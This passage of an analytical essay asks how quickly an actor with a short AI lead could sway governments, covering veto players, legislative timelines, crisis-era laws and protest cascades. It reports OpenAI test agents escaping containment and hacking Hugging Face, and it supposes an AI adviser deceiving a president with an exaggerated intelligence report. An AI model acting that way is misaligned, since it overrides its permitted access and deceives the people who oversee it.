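But everybody in Washington knew that Manchin's vote was decisive. Colleagues and White House officials negotiated with him for months, energy companies donated to his campaign, and protesters paddled kayaks up to his houseboat. A new adviser, human or AI, would have had to compete with all of them. In the debater experiments, AI models owed much of their advantage to the number of claims they could make. Making many claims would probably help less with a senator who already gets more briefings than he can read. An AI might do better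 by studying his votes, his donors and his state to work out what he would accept, although good lobbyists already do this.

The person whose support decides the outcome also changes from bill to bill. A company can spend years getting to know a senator and then find that the next close vote depends on somebody else.

### A law can outlast the persuasion behind it

Suppose the three players on the line adopt a policy of 5.3, and a month later the third player goes back to wanting 8. The new status quo lies between the ideals of 2 and 8, so no change can pass. The third player regrets its vote but can't reverse the policy unless the other two agree.

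This helps anyone whose persuasion fades quickly. An AI that wins over a veto player only has to keep that player's support until the vote. If the third player ruled alone, it could restore its preferred policy as soon as it changed its mind.

Vetoes help even more when someone wants to prevent a change. To keep the policy at 6 in the original example, a company only needs the player at 8 to keep refusing. A leading AI developer that is content with the existing rules may therefore need very little political influence during its lead.

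### How long ordinary laws take

Members of the US Congress introduced about 19,000 bills and resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and fewer than 300 became law. Bills that pass commonly take most of a year from introduction to signature. Bills that haven't passed expire when the two-year Congress ends, and their supporters have to start again. Counting from a bill's latest introduction can leave out a year or more of earlier work.

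The European Union is slower. According to the European Parliament, laws that it agreed with the member states at first reading, the most common route, took about 18 months on average in its 2014–2019 term.

| Law | First introduced | Signed or adopted | Months | When the main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law forcing a sale of TikTok | March 2024 | April 2024 | Under 2 | January 2025 |
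| US Take It Down Act, on intimate images, including AI fakes | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11 | May 2026 for platforms |
| California's SB 53, on advanced AI | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, on advanced AI | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | 37 | In stages from February 2025 |

Only the TikTok law passed quickly enough to fit within a six-month lead. Both parties feared Chinese control of the app, and Congress attached the measure to an urgent foreign aid package. But the law gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, about nine months to sell, and President Trump then delayed enforcement for another year.

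California's nine months look fast partly because SB 53 was a second attempt. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced the broader SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed SB 53 almost 20 months after Wiener introduced that first bill. In New York, both chambers had passed the RAISE Act by June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed the weakened version six months later. A governor who can veto a bill gains bargaining power by waiting, so she has little reason to hurry.

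### Thirty-nine months for the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From the proposal to Parliament's position | April 2021 to June 2023 | 26 |
| Negotiations between Parliament and the member states | June to December 2023 | 6 |
| Legal checks, translation and final votes | December 2023 to May 2024 | 5 |
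| Publication and waiting period | May to August 2024 | 2 |

Parliament's committees took until December 2021 just to settle which of them would lead. Members then proposed more than 3,000 amendments. ChatGPT came out while they were still working, and this advance in AI slowed the law because they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely covered.

After the Act entered into force, its rules were to apply in stages. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due in August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. On that timetable, some of the Act's main duties would begin more than seven years after the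 Commission first proposed the Act.

A company that wanted to weaken the Act had many chances to do so in that time. But if a company wanted a new EU law, a six-month lead would probably end before Parliament had chosen a committee to handle the proposal.

### Congress in 2026

Congress had still not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI by early December 2026, despite no shortage of proposals. In June, two House members, one from each party, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A leading House Democrat undercut it within a week (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026).

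The Senate seemed closer to agreement in September. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The draft would have given AI firms a duty of care, which would legally require them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also have overridden state laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

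Nineteen days later the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that the parties had not agreed on the bill and that his committee couldn't take it up before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Congress nor the president hurried to act, even as the technology industry's warnings about AI grew more urgent.

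The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, but any one of the 100 senators can block it. Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried this on 29 September with a bill on AI risk management and security, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The next day Cruz also blocked a fellow Republican's bill that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*). The ordinary route needs only 60 senators, but it can take days of floor time, which Senate leaders ration.

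Public concern hasn't removed these obstacles. Hickok and Rotenberg report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. They blame Chuck Schumer, who sought a bipartisan AI law as majority leader in 2023, for doing much of the work in private. Open hearings might not have produced 60 votes either.

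The election changes who must agree before policy changes. Senator Hickenlooper's office called for the next majority leader to have a plan for AI regulation on "day one" and suggested a special committee on AI. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the new Congress could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. They could instead abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, as both parties have already done for judges. But if every senator voted, they would still be 11 votes short of the 67 needed to override a presidential veto.

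President Trump is therefore the hardest veto player to avoid until January 2029. A company with influence over him could stop almost any federal AI law it disliked. To pass a law it wanted, it would also need a majority in the House and enough votes in the Senate.

### Governments with fewer vetoes

China kept its zero-Covid policy of lockdowns and mass testing for almost three years, then dropped most of it within days. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a locked-down part of Ürümqi killed ten people and set off protests in many cities. On 7 December the government ended most compulsory testing and let people with mild infections isolate at home. No opposition party, court or second chamber could delay the decision.

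Thirteen days may understate how long the change took. The government had already loosened some rules on 11 November, and the virus was spreading faster than officials could contain it, so it is hard to know how much the protests mattered. The speed left little time to vaccinate older people or stock up on medicines. Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated that 1.87 million more people over 30 died in the next two months than normally would have.

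Ordinary Chinese legislation is much slower. In *Authoritarian Gridlock?*, Truex (2020) found that China's legislature failed to pass 48 per cent of laws within the period it had planned, and that about 12 per cent took more than ten years. Ministries and party bodies can delay a law even without a formal veto, at least until the top leaders care enough to overrule them.

Budgets show a similar mixture of long delays and sudden changes. *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes* (Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues, 2017) compared spending in Brazil, Turkey, Malta and Russia in their more and less democratic periods. Under authoritarian rule, budgets tended to stay nearly the same for longer and then change by larger amounts. Chan and Zhao (2016) found the same tendency in China.

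The usual explanation for this is that the ruler doesn't hear about problems in time, even though he faces few veto players and could make small corrections every year. Suppose a country needs to move 20 per cent of its spending from roads to hospitals over ten years. In a democracy, newspapers, opposition parties and voters might force a shift of about 2 points a year. In an autocracy, local officials may hide the bad news, and few people want to tell the ruler that his policy is failing. If he finds out in the tenth year, he can order the whole 20-point shift at once.

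An outsider trying to persuade an autocrat's small circle would have fewer people to win over but would find it harder to tell whether the effort was working. Members risk their careers or freedom by contradicting the ruler, so several could privately agree with the outsider while policy stayed the same. During a six-month lead, the most likely result is no visible change, with a small chance of a very large one.

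An AI adviser might reduce this problem by telling the ruler what his officials won't. It could make small corrections more common, if he trusted it and nobody around him controlled its answers. But those officials have good reasons to keep it away from him, and a foreign company's AI would also be suspected of spying. Even if the ruler followed its advice, he could reverse the decision a month later as easily as he made it.

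### What AI could speed up

Besides drafting laws, AI could compare 3,000 amendments and translate the resulting text into the EU's 24 official languages. The AI Act's legal checks, translation and final votes took about five months. If AI had saved four of those months, the law would have taken 35 months instead of 39.

An AI could save more time in bargaining, because real negotiators don't know what the others would accept and often exaggerate their own demands. Researchers also have trouble knowing what the players want, and some of the studies that Ganghof (2003) reviewed assume it while others try to measure it. An AI could use votes, speeches and private conversations to estimate what each legislator would accept and predict how a vote would go.

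An AI could also look for trades between bills. The player at 8 loses half a point if policy moves from 6 to 5.5, but might agree in return for a new hospital in her district. With thousands of bills pending, an AI could check far more of these combinations than party managers can. If no acceptable trade exists, though, faster bargaining only lets the players find that out sooner. In an election year, players may also refuse a deal because it would give their opponents a victory, which seems to be a common reason for delay.

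Opponents can use the same tools to delay a policy change. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used software to generate more than 80 million amendments to a constitutional reform. The Senate's president threw out most of them because nobody could have read them in time, and the Senate passed the reform a few weeks later. Modern AI could write amendments that are much harder to dismiss as nonsense.

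Other delays are legal minimums. National parliaments in the EU normally get eight weeks to examine a proposed EU law, and a new regulation normally takes effect 20 days after publication. California's legislature normally has to wait 30 days before acting on a new bill and must publish the final text 72 hours before the last vote. New York requires three days between the final text and the vote. These delays are meant to give legislators and the public time to read a bill and object to it, so a better argument for the bill doesn't justify skipping them.

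These periods, eight weeks and 20 days, total 76 days, while the AI Act took 39 months. In principle, a determined majority with excellent AI could therefore pass major laws several times faster than now without breaking any rule. Two-chamber votes, committee hearings and supermajorities would still take time, partly because their designers wanted to make hasty decisions difficult.

Legislators can also often waive the minimums. In California, three-quarters of a house can waive the 30-day wait, and a New York governor can declare a bill urgent enough to skip the three days. Such waivers are easiest to get when hardly anyone objects to the bill or when an emergency makes objecting look irresponsible, so a company can't count on one if its bill divides the legislature.

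## What can a crisis make governments decide in days or weeks?

Legislatures that usually take most of a year to pass a law have sometimes passed one within a week of a disaster. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that run more or less separately: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood and who holds office. A decision can pass during a "policy window", a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

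A crisis can change the public mood overnight, but it can't produce a well-tested proposal. Somebody has to work out the details and the cost, then spend years getting legislators used to the idea, which Kingdon called "softening up". When a policy window opens, officials choose from the proposals that are ready, even if supporters designed them for a different problem. Supporters of mass transit in the United States, for example, promoted it first as a cure for traffic jams, then for air pollution and then for the energy shortage. The window closes when attention moves on or when officials feel they have done something.

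AI could draft a bill for every disaster anyone can think of, but opponents could do the same, so having a finished text would be less of an advantage than it was when Kingdon wrote. Legislators who already know a proposal and are willing to defend it would still be scarce.

### Six fast decisions

| Trigger | Measure | Legal force | Days | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Authorisation of military force | 18 September 2001 | 7 | No end date; presidents still relied on it 20 years later |
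| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Patriot Act | 26 October 2001 | 45 | Mostly permanent; three surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | US bank rescue | 3 October 2008 | 18 | New commitments ended in October 2010 |
| US national emergency over Covid, 13 March 2020 | Pandemic relief law (CARES Act) | 27 March 2020 | 14 | Extra $600 a week for the unemployed ended that July; some other parts ran longer |
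| Reichstag fire, 27 February 1933 | Reichstag Fire Decree | 28 February 1933 | 1 | Until 1945 |
| Reichstag fire, 27 February 1933 | Enabling Act | 24 March 1933 | 25 | Four years at first, renewed until 1945 |

Some of these decisions look faster than they were because of the event chosen as the trigger. The United States confirmed its first Covid case in January 2020, and American banks had been losing money on bad mortgages since 2007.

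All six would fit within a six-month AI lead, and several lasted far longer than the emergency that prompted them. Someone who got a clause into the Patriot Act in October 2001 could have benefited from it for many years.

### What officials had ready

The US Justice Department had wanted several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers since the 1990s, and it sent Congress a proposal eight days after the September 11 attacks. The authorisation of force needed less preparation because its main clause is 60 words long. The White House offered a draft the day after the attacks, and Congress cut a phrase from it that would have let the president use force to prevent any future terrorism, whoever was behind it.

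In April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers failed, two Treasury officials wrote a ten-page rescue plan that became known as "Break the Glass". It proposed buying bad mortgage assets from banks and listed buying shares in the banks as an alternative. In 2020, senators reused the one-off payments to households that Congress had tried in 2001 and 2008, and expanded an existing loan scheme for small businesses.

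German officials based the Reichstag Fire Decree on an emergency decree from July 1932. The Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament, had milder precedents from 1923. Hitler's cabinet had been discussing an enabling law since its first days in office, four weeks before the fire.

### Why the veto players gave way

In 2001 hardly any legislator wanted to seem to obstruct the response to an attack. The House authorised force by 420 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0. The Patriot Act met a little more resistance. A House committee had unanimously approved a milder bill, but party leaders replaced it with a tougher one and rushed it to a vote. Sceptics won expiry dates for many of the surveillance powers, though Congress later made most of those powers permanent.

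The bank rescue shows that the result can be uncertain even at the height of a crisis. On 29 September 2008, five weeks before an election, the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205. Many voters hated the idea of rescuing bankers. The Dow Jones index fell by 7 per cent that day. The Senate then added tax breaks and more insurance for bank deposits, and four days after the defeat the House passed the new version by 263 to 171. The proposal was ready before the first vote, but passing it took the fall in share prices and some bargaining.

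The Treasury had asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the vote it announced it would buy shares in banks instead, which the law was broad enough to allow. A company that had spent the crisis lobbying on how to price those assets would have wasted much of its effort.

In March 2020, Senate Democrats twice blocked the relief bill and got more money for hospitals and the unemployed before it passed 96 to 0. Even at the start of a pandemic, a party with enough votes to block a bill could use the urgency to demand more in exchange for its votes.

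Germany in 1933 was different because the government used force. President Hindenburg signed the decree after ministers told him that the fire was the start of a communist uprising. The decree suspended basic rights, so the police could lock up opponents without trial. The Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority. By the time of the vote, the 81 Communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber. The Catholic Centre Party voted for the act after Hitler promised to respect the churches and the president's powers, and only the Social Democrats voted against it. Hitler was already chancellor, and Hermann Göring, a Nazi minister, controlled the Prussian police, so the Nazis could remove some of the people who could have blocked them instead of persuading them.

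### Six hours of martial law

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, also tried to use emergency powers against a hostile parliament. He declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and his martial law commander banned all political activity. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but 190 of its 300 members got inside, some by climbing the fence. All 190, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted at about 1 a.m. to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it, and Yoon did so at about 4.30 a.m. Parliament impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

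Yoon had prepared for months, discussing martial law with senior officers, according to prosecutors. He failed because he had no crisis that other politicians recognised and because he didn't keep legislators out of the building. He complained of "anti-state forces" and of an opposition that kept cutting his budget and impeaching his officials, which most people saw as ordinary, if bitter, politics. If the soldiers had been faster or more willing, the night might have gone very differently, so his failure doesn't show that constitutions reliably stop such attempts.

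### Most shocks change little

Some disasters lead to no new law, and lists of famous emergency laws leave them out. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on more gun sales, and senators from both parties had a bill ready. In April 2013 it got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. A school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022 led to a narrower federal gun law 32 days later. Few people could have predicted which of the two shootings would lead to a law.

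Systematic research also finds that shocks often change little. *Exposure to Natural Hazard Events Unassociated with Policy Change for Improved Disaster Risk Reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) followed 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more disasters, or worse ones, generally did no more to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk than other countries. The study covers gradual progress in one area of policy, so it could have missed an occasional dramatic law. But if disasters usually led to reform, the pattern should have been visible in the data.

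Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that a mass shooting led to 15 per cent more gun bills in the state's legislature over the following year. The number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in states with Republican legislatures, but the researchers found no significant effect on new laws in states with Democratic ones. Campaigners who waited for a shooting to win stricter rules would therefore often have seen the rules loosened instead.

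Preparation seems to help. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared how the US Congress responded to earthquakes and hurricanes. Earthquakes led to more discussion of new policy, partly because an organised group of scientists and engineers was ready with proposals. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly talked about relief money.

### What officials did after the Hugging Face break-in

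In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Legislators unveiled a bill within two days of the incident. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on 23 July that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, reported that leading AI firms would have to build a shutdown switch, which the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use. Legislators had probably been considering such a scheme before the incident, because 48 hours is too short to work one out from nothing.

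On 3 September, two House members, one from each party, then unveiled a bill on security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). By 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's position put him at odds with many of his fellow Republicans and with the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

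In Congress, the House cybersecurity panel requested a briefing on 3 August, as Reuters reported that day in *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach* (2026). Hawley opened a Senate investigation on 9 September. At his subcommittee's hearing three weeks later, he described his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear.

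Four and a half months after the announcement, Congress still had not passed a general AI safety law. Senate talks on one had stalled, and the break-in may not have been what started them. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites people close to the negotiations who said the main motive for the talks was a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. An actor waiting for a crisis could easily have prepared for the wrong event.

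The White House responded mainly with voluntary measures. At first it monitored the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). In August it finished a framework for testing new models. This was not really a quick reaction, because President Trump had already ordered work on early government access to models on 2 June, with tasks due within 60 days (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

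On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with the heads of the main AI companies. He also signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and several proposals, but the president didn't want a binding law.

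State officials could act without a vote. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. California sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, Boone reports. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

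Filing a lawsuit doesn't change what a company may do, and a court could take years to decide this one. The quickest practical change came from OpenAI itself. About four weeks after the announcement, it said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A crisis can therefore reduce a leading developer's lead before any government decides anything.

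The incident was serious, but it didn't visibly hurt ordinary people the way a bank collapse or a pandemic does. A worse incident might well produce a law in weeks. Officials also moved faster on the cryptography disclosures in the autumn, when they already had newer standards to recommend.

### Waiting for a crisis

Someone who expects an AI lead to bring political power quickly can argue that these delays don't matter much, because a patient actor could prepare proposals, build friendships, and wait for a crisis. Waiting is easy for a company with plenty of money, and perhaps even easier for an AI.

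The argument is reasonable over a decade but weak over six months. Suppose again that crises arrive at random, at a rate of λ per year, but that only a share s of them lead to a major law, and that the actor gets its proposal into such a law with probability w. The chance of at least one success in D years is

P = 1 − e^(−λswD).

In an example with invented numbers, one shock occurs each year, one in five shocks leads to a major law, and preparation raises w from 10 to 50 per cent.

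| | Six months | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared actor | 1% | 18% |
| Prepared actor | 5% | 63% |

Preparation makes the actor about five times as likely to succeed during a short lead, but the actor still fails 19 times out of 20. The true odds are a little worse, because a shock in the sixth month comes too late for a law that takes six weeks to pass. Working in several countries would improve the odds, but the actor would have to prepare in each one.

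The actor can do much of the preparation before its lead begins. It can draft bills, get to know the officials who would handle an emergency, and learn which powers they could use without a new law. Any well-funded lobby can do the same without the best AI. A six-month lead would help most if a crisis occurred during it, since a government that has to decide in days may rely heavily on whoever can analyse the situation fastest.

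### Provoking one

A leader could try to choose when a crisis happens by provoking one, but the attempt may fail. South Korean prosecutors accuse Yoon of having drones flown over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, which he denies. North Korea protested loudly but didn't attack. If the charge is true, Yoon didn't get the crisis he wanted, and the attempt led to a criminal case against him.

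The Reichstag fire is uncertain evidence for provocation. Police caught a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, in the building, and many historians think he acted alone, though others still suspect the Nazis. Either way, the Nazis benefited because they were already in government and blamed their enemies within hours.

A better precedent is a crisis that leaders misread or exaggerated. On 4 August 1964 the US Navy reported a North Vietnamese attack on two of its ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack almost certainly never happened. President Johnson's officials had drafted a resolution on the use of force that spring, and three days after the report Congress passed a similar one with two votes against. Congress did not repeal it until January 1971. An AI that summarised intelligence for a president might be able to turn a doubtful report into an emergency in the same way, without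 causing any real event.

I think this is the most worrying version of the argument, because it requires only a trusted position and a few days. But the adviser would already have to hold that position, and the deception would have to go undetected until the decision was made. In 1964 few people outside the government could check what had happened at sea. Today commercial satellites, foreign governments and a rival's AI might expose a false report within hours, although officials in a hurry might decide before then.

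An AI company that provoked or exaggerated a crisis about AI would risk becoming the target of investigations and lawsuits itself. OpenAI spent the autumn responding to subpoenas, questions from senators and a lawsuit after its agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody has suggested that it wanted them to. A company that deliberately caused a crisis could expect much worse, and its rivals would have strong reason to help the investigators.

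## How quickly can mass protest or a coup bring down a government?

In most of the emergencies above, the decision-makers were still in office a month later, but some crises remove them. Nepal's prime minister resigned in September 2025, one day after the first big protest against his government. In December 2024 Bashar al-Assad, whose family had ruled Syria for more than 50 years, fled 11 days after rebels launched an offensive. Elections and legislation are rarely that fast, so a short AI lead might seem long enough to change who governs.

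### One person in a hundred

Protests can grow suddenly because people look at how many others have joined before they join themselves. In a riot, each extra rioter makes the police less likely to arrest any particular one. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. A hothead may have a threshold of 0 and a cautious shopkeeper a threshold of 80.

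In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the riot ends with the first person, because nobody is willing to be second. Although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both cases, a newspaper would report a radical mob in the first and a lone troublemaker in the second.

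More generally, if r is the share of people already rioting and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are r or less, then

share rioting at the next step = F(r),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter tried this with a bell-shaped spread of thresholds around an average of 25. When the standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) was just under 12.2, about six people ended up rioting. Just above 12.2, nearly 100 did. A poll of people's average willingness to protest would have found no difference between the two crowds.

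The size of a riot also depends on who happens to turn up. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and 100 of its people gather at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that nobody has a threshold of 0, and a 14 per cent chance that exactly one person does but nobody has a threshold of 1 per cent. So about half of these crowds produce at most one rioter.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated crowds whose members sometimes join too early or hang back too long. These errors made outcomes easier to predict, because somebody would usually fill a gap like the missing threshold of 1 by accident. They also let some protests start without a natural instigator, which Macy and Evtushenko think may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Real crowds are therefore probably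 less fragile than the one in Granovetter's example.

### Why 1989 surprised nearly everyone

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that many people hide their real opinion of their government because stating it could hurt them. This behavior, which he calls preference falsification, makes forecasting harder. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for a public position against the discomfort of misrepresenting their views. As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes safer, and the people who most dislike the government tend to switch first.

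Private anger can therefore build up for years without any visible change. In Granovetter's second crowd, one person riots and 99 stand by. If a policeman's insult lowers one bystander's threshold from 2 to 1, all 100 people will riot, though nobody watching a minute earlier would have expected it.

In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. Kuran reports that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted it would succeed. In December 1978 Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out, and two months later he was in power. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, expected his own generation to die before the revolution reached Russia, and the tsar fell within weeks.

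Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. By hiding their dislike of their governments, people had misled each other about the chances of a successful revolt. Kuran had a question added to a survey of East Germans in early 1990, and about three-quarters said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. Some governments had evidence of the discontent but kept it secret. Czechoslovakia's official polling bulletin carried a warning to researchers that its results were "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

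The theory is hard to test because the decisive facts stay hidden until afterwards. It can explain a government's fall by concealed opposition, and its survival by either real support or the lack of a trigger. Kuran's one firm prediction is that revolutions will continue to surprise the world.

### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

The protests in Leipzig, East Germany's second city, are among the best-studied examples. About 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church on 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). Three weeks later about 5,000 people marched, and the surprised police did not intervene, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989*. It was the first of thirteen consecutive Monday marches. About 70,000 people came on 9 October, though researchers have since questioned that figure. DW puts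 the crowd on 16 October at over 100,000. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, according to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). The Berlin Wall opened three days later.

Between 25 September and 9 October the crowd doubled about every four days. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, explains the growth by treating each march as a signal. People knew how the regime had treated them but not how many others felt the same, and when a crowd was bigger than they expected, they learned that more people shared their discontent than they had thought. The turnout of ordinary, moderate people was more informative than that of known dissidents, who would have protested anyway. Once everybody knew how unpopular the regime was, people had less to learn from the marches, which slowly died out by 1991.

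Lohmann's 1997 essay gives a small example of how much expectations matter. Ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. A new regime is worth 1 to each person, and revolting costs each a random amount between 0 and 1, which only that person knows. Each person revolts if the cost is lower than the chance that their action will be decisive. Lohmann finds three outcomes in which everybody's expectations about the others turn out to be right. The chance that each person revolts determines the chance that the regime falls.

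| Chance that each person revolts | Chance that the regime falls |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 28% | 57% |

A regime facing the same ten people, with the same grievances and risks, may be perfectly safe or more likely than not to fall, depending only on what those people expect of each other.

Protesters may not judge their chances so accurately. Opp, Voss and Gern, in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in 1990 and concluded that people had protested partly because they overestimated their own influence. Lohmann objected that anyone who has just taken part in a successful revolution will remember having mattered. Opp replied that a survey is a better guide to protesters' attitudes than a model with unrealistic assumptions. If Opp is right, a persuader could bring people out by flattering them about their importance, whereas on Lohmann's view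 people would want believable evidence of what others were going to do.

On 9 October the security forces could still have stopped the marches. *9 October in Leipzig* reports that about 8,000 of them were in the city and withdrew after no order to intervene came from Berlin. In December the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the police had live ammunition and that Egon Krenz, the politician in charge of security, did not tell them to let the march proceed until it had begun. Nine days later Krenz replaced Erich Honecker as East Germany's leader. The regime had survived a revolt by half a million East Germans in June 1953 because Soviet tanks put it down, but in 1989 the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

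### Six governments that fell within weeks

The table counts from the first large protest, or from the start of the offensive in Syria, to the leader's resignation or flight.

| Case | Dates | Days | What the security forces did | In power a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 25 September to 18 October 1989 | 23 | Beat some protesters, then held back from 9 October | West Germany's government, after reunification |
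| Tunisia | 17 December 2010 to 14 January 2011 | 28 | Police shot protesters; the army did not save the president | An elected coalition led by Ennahda, an Islamist party |
| Egypt | 25 January to 11 February 2011 | 17 | Police attacked protesters; the army refused to, then took power | The army's ruling council |
| Bangladesh | 1 July to 5 August 2024 | 35 | Police killed hundreds; the army would not clear the streets | An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus |
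| Syria | 27 November to 8 December 2024 | 11 | Most soldiers retreated or deserted | Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the offensive |
| Nepal | 8 to 9 September 2025 | 1 | Police killed 19 people on the first day; the army then took over the streets | A government under Balendra Shah, elected in March 2026 |

The army did not fight for the leader to the end in any of the six cases. Police violence often made things worse for the government. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes how outrage at the July killings in Bangladesh brought out the crowds that drove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina from the country in August.

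These dates leave out years of preparation. Syria's civil war had begun in 2011, and al-Sharaa's group had governed part of the north-west for years. Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, which had rescued Assad before, were occupied or weakened by other wars. In Leipzig, a small congregation had met on Mondays to pray for peace since the early 1980s.

Nepal's protesters chose a new leader almost as fast as they removed the old one. After Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned, the army asked them to suggest a successor. They debated the choice in an online chat group on Discord with more than 100,000 members. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won about half of some 7,700 votes in a poll there, and the president swore her in as interim prime minister on 12 September, three days after Oli resigned.

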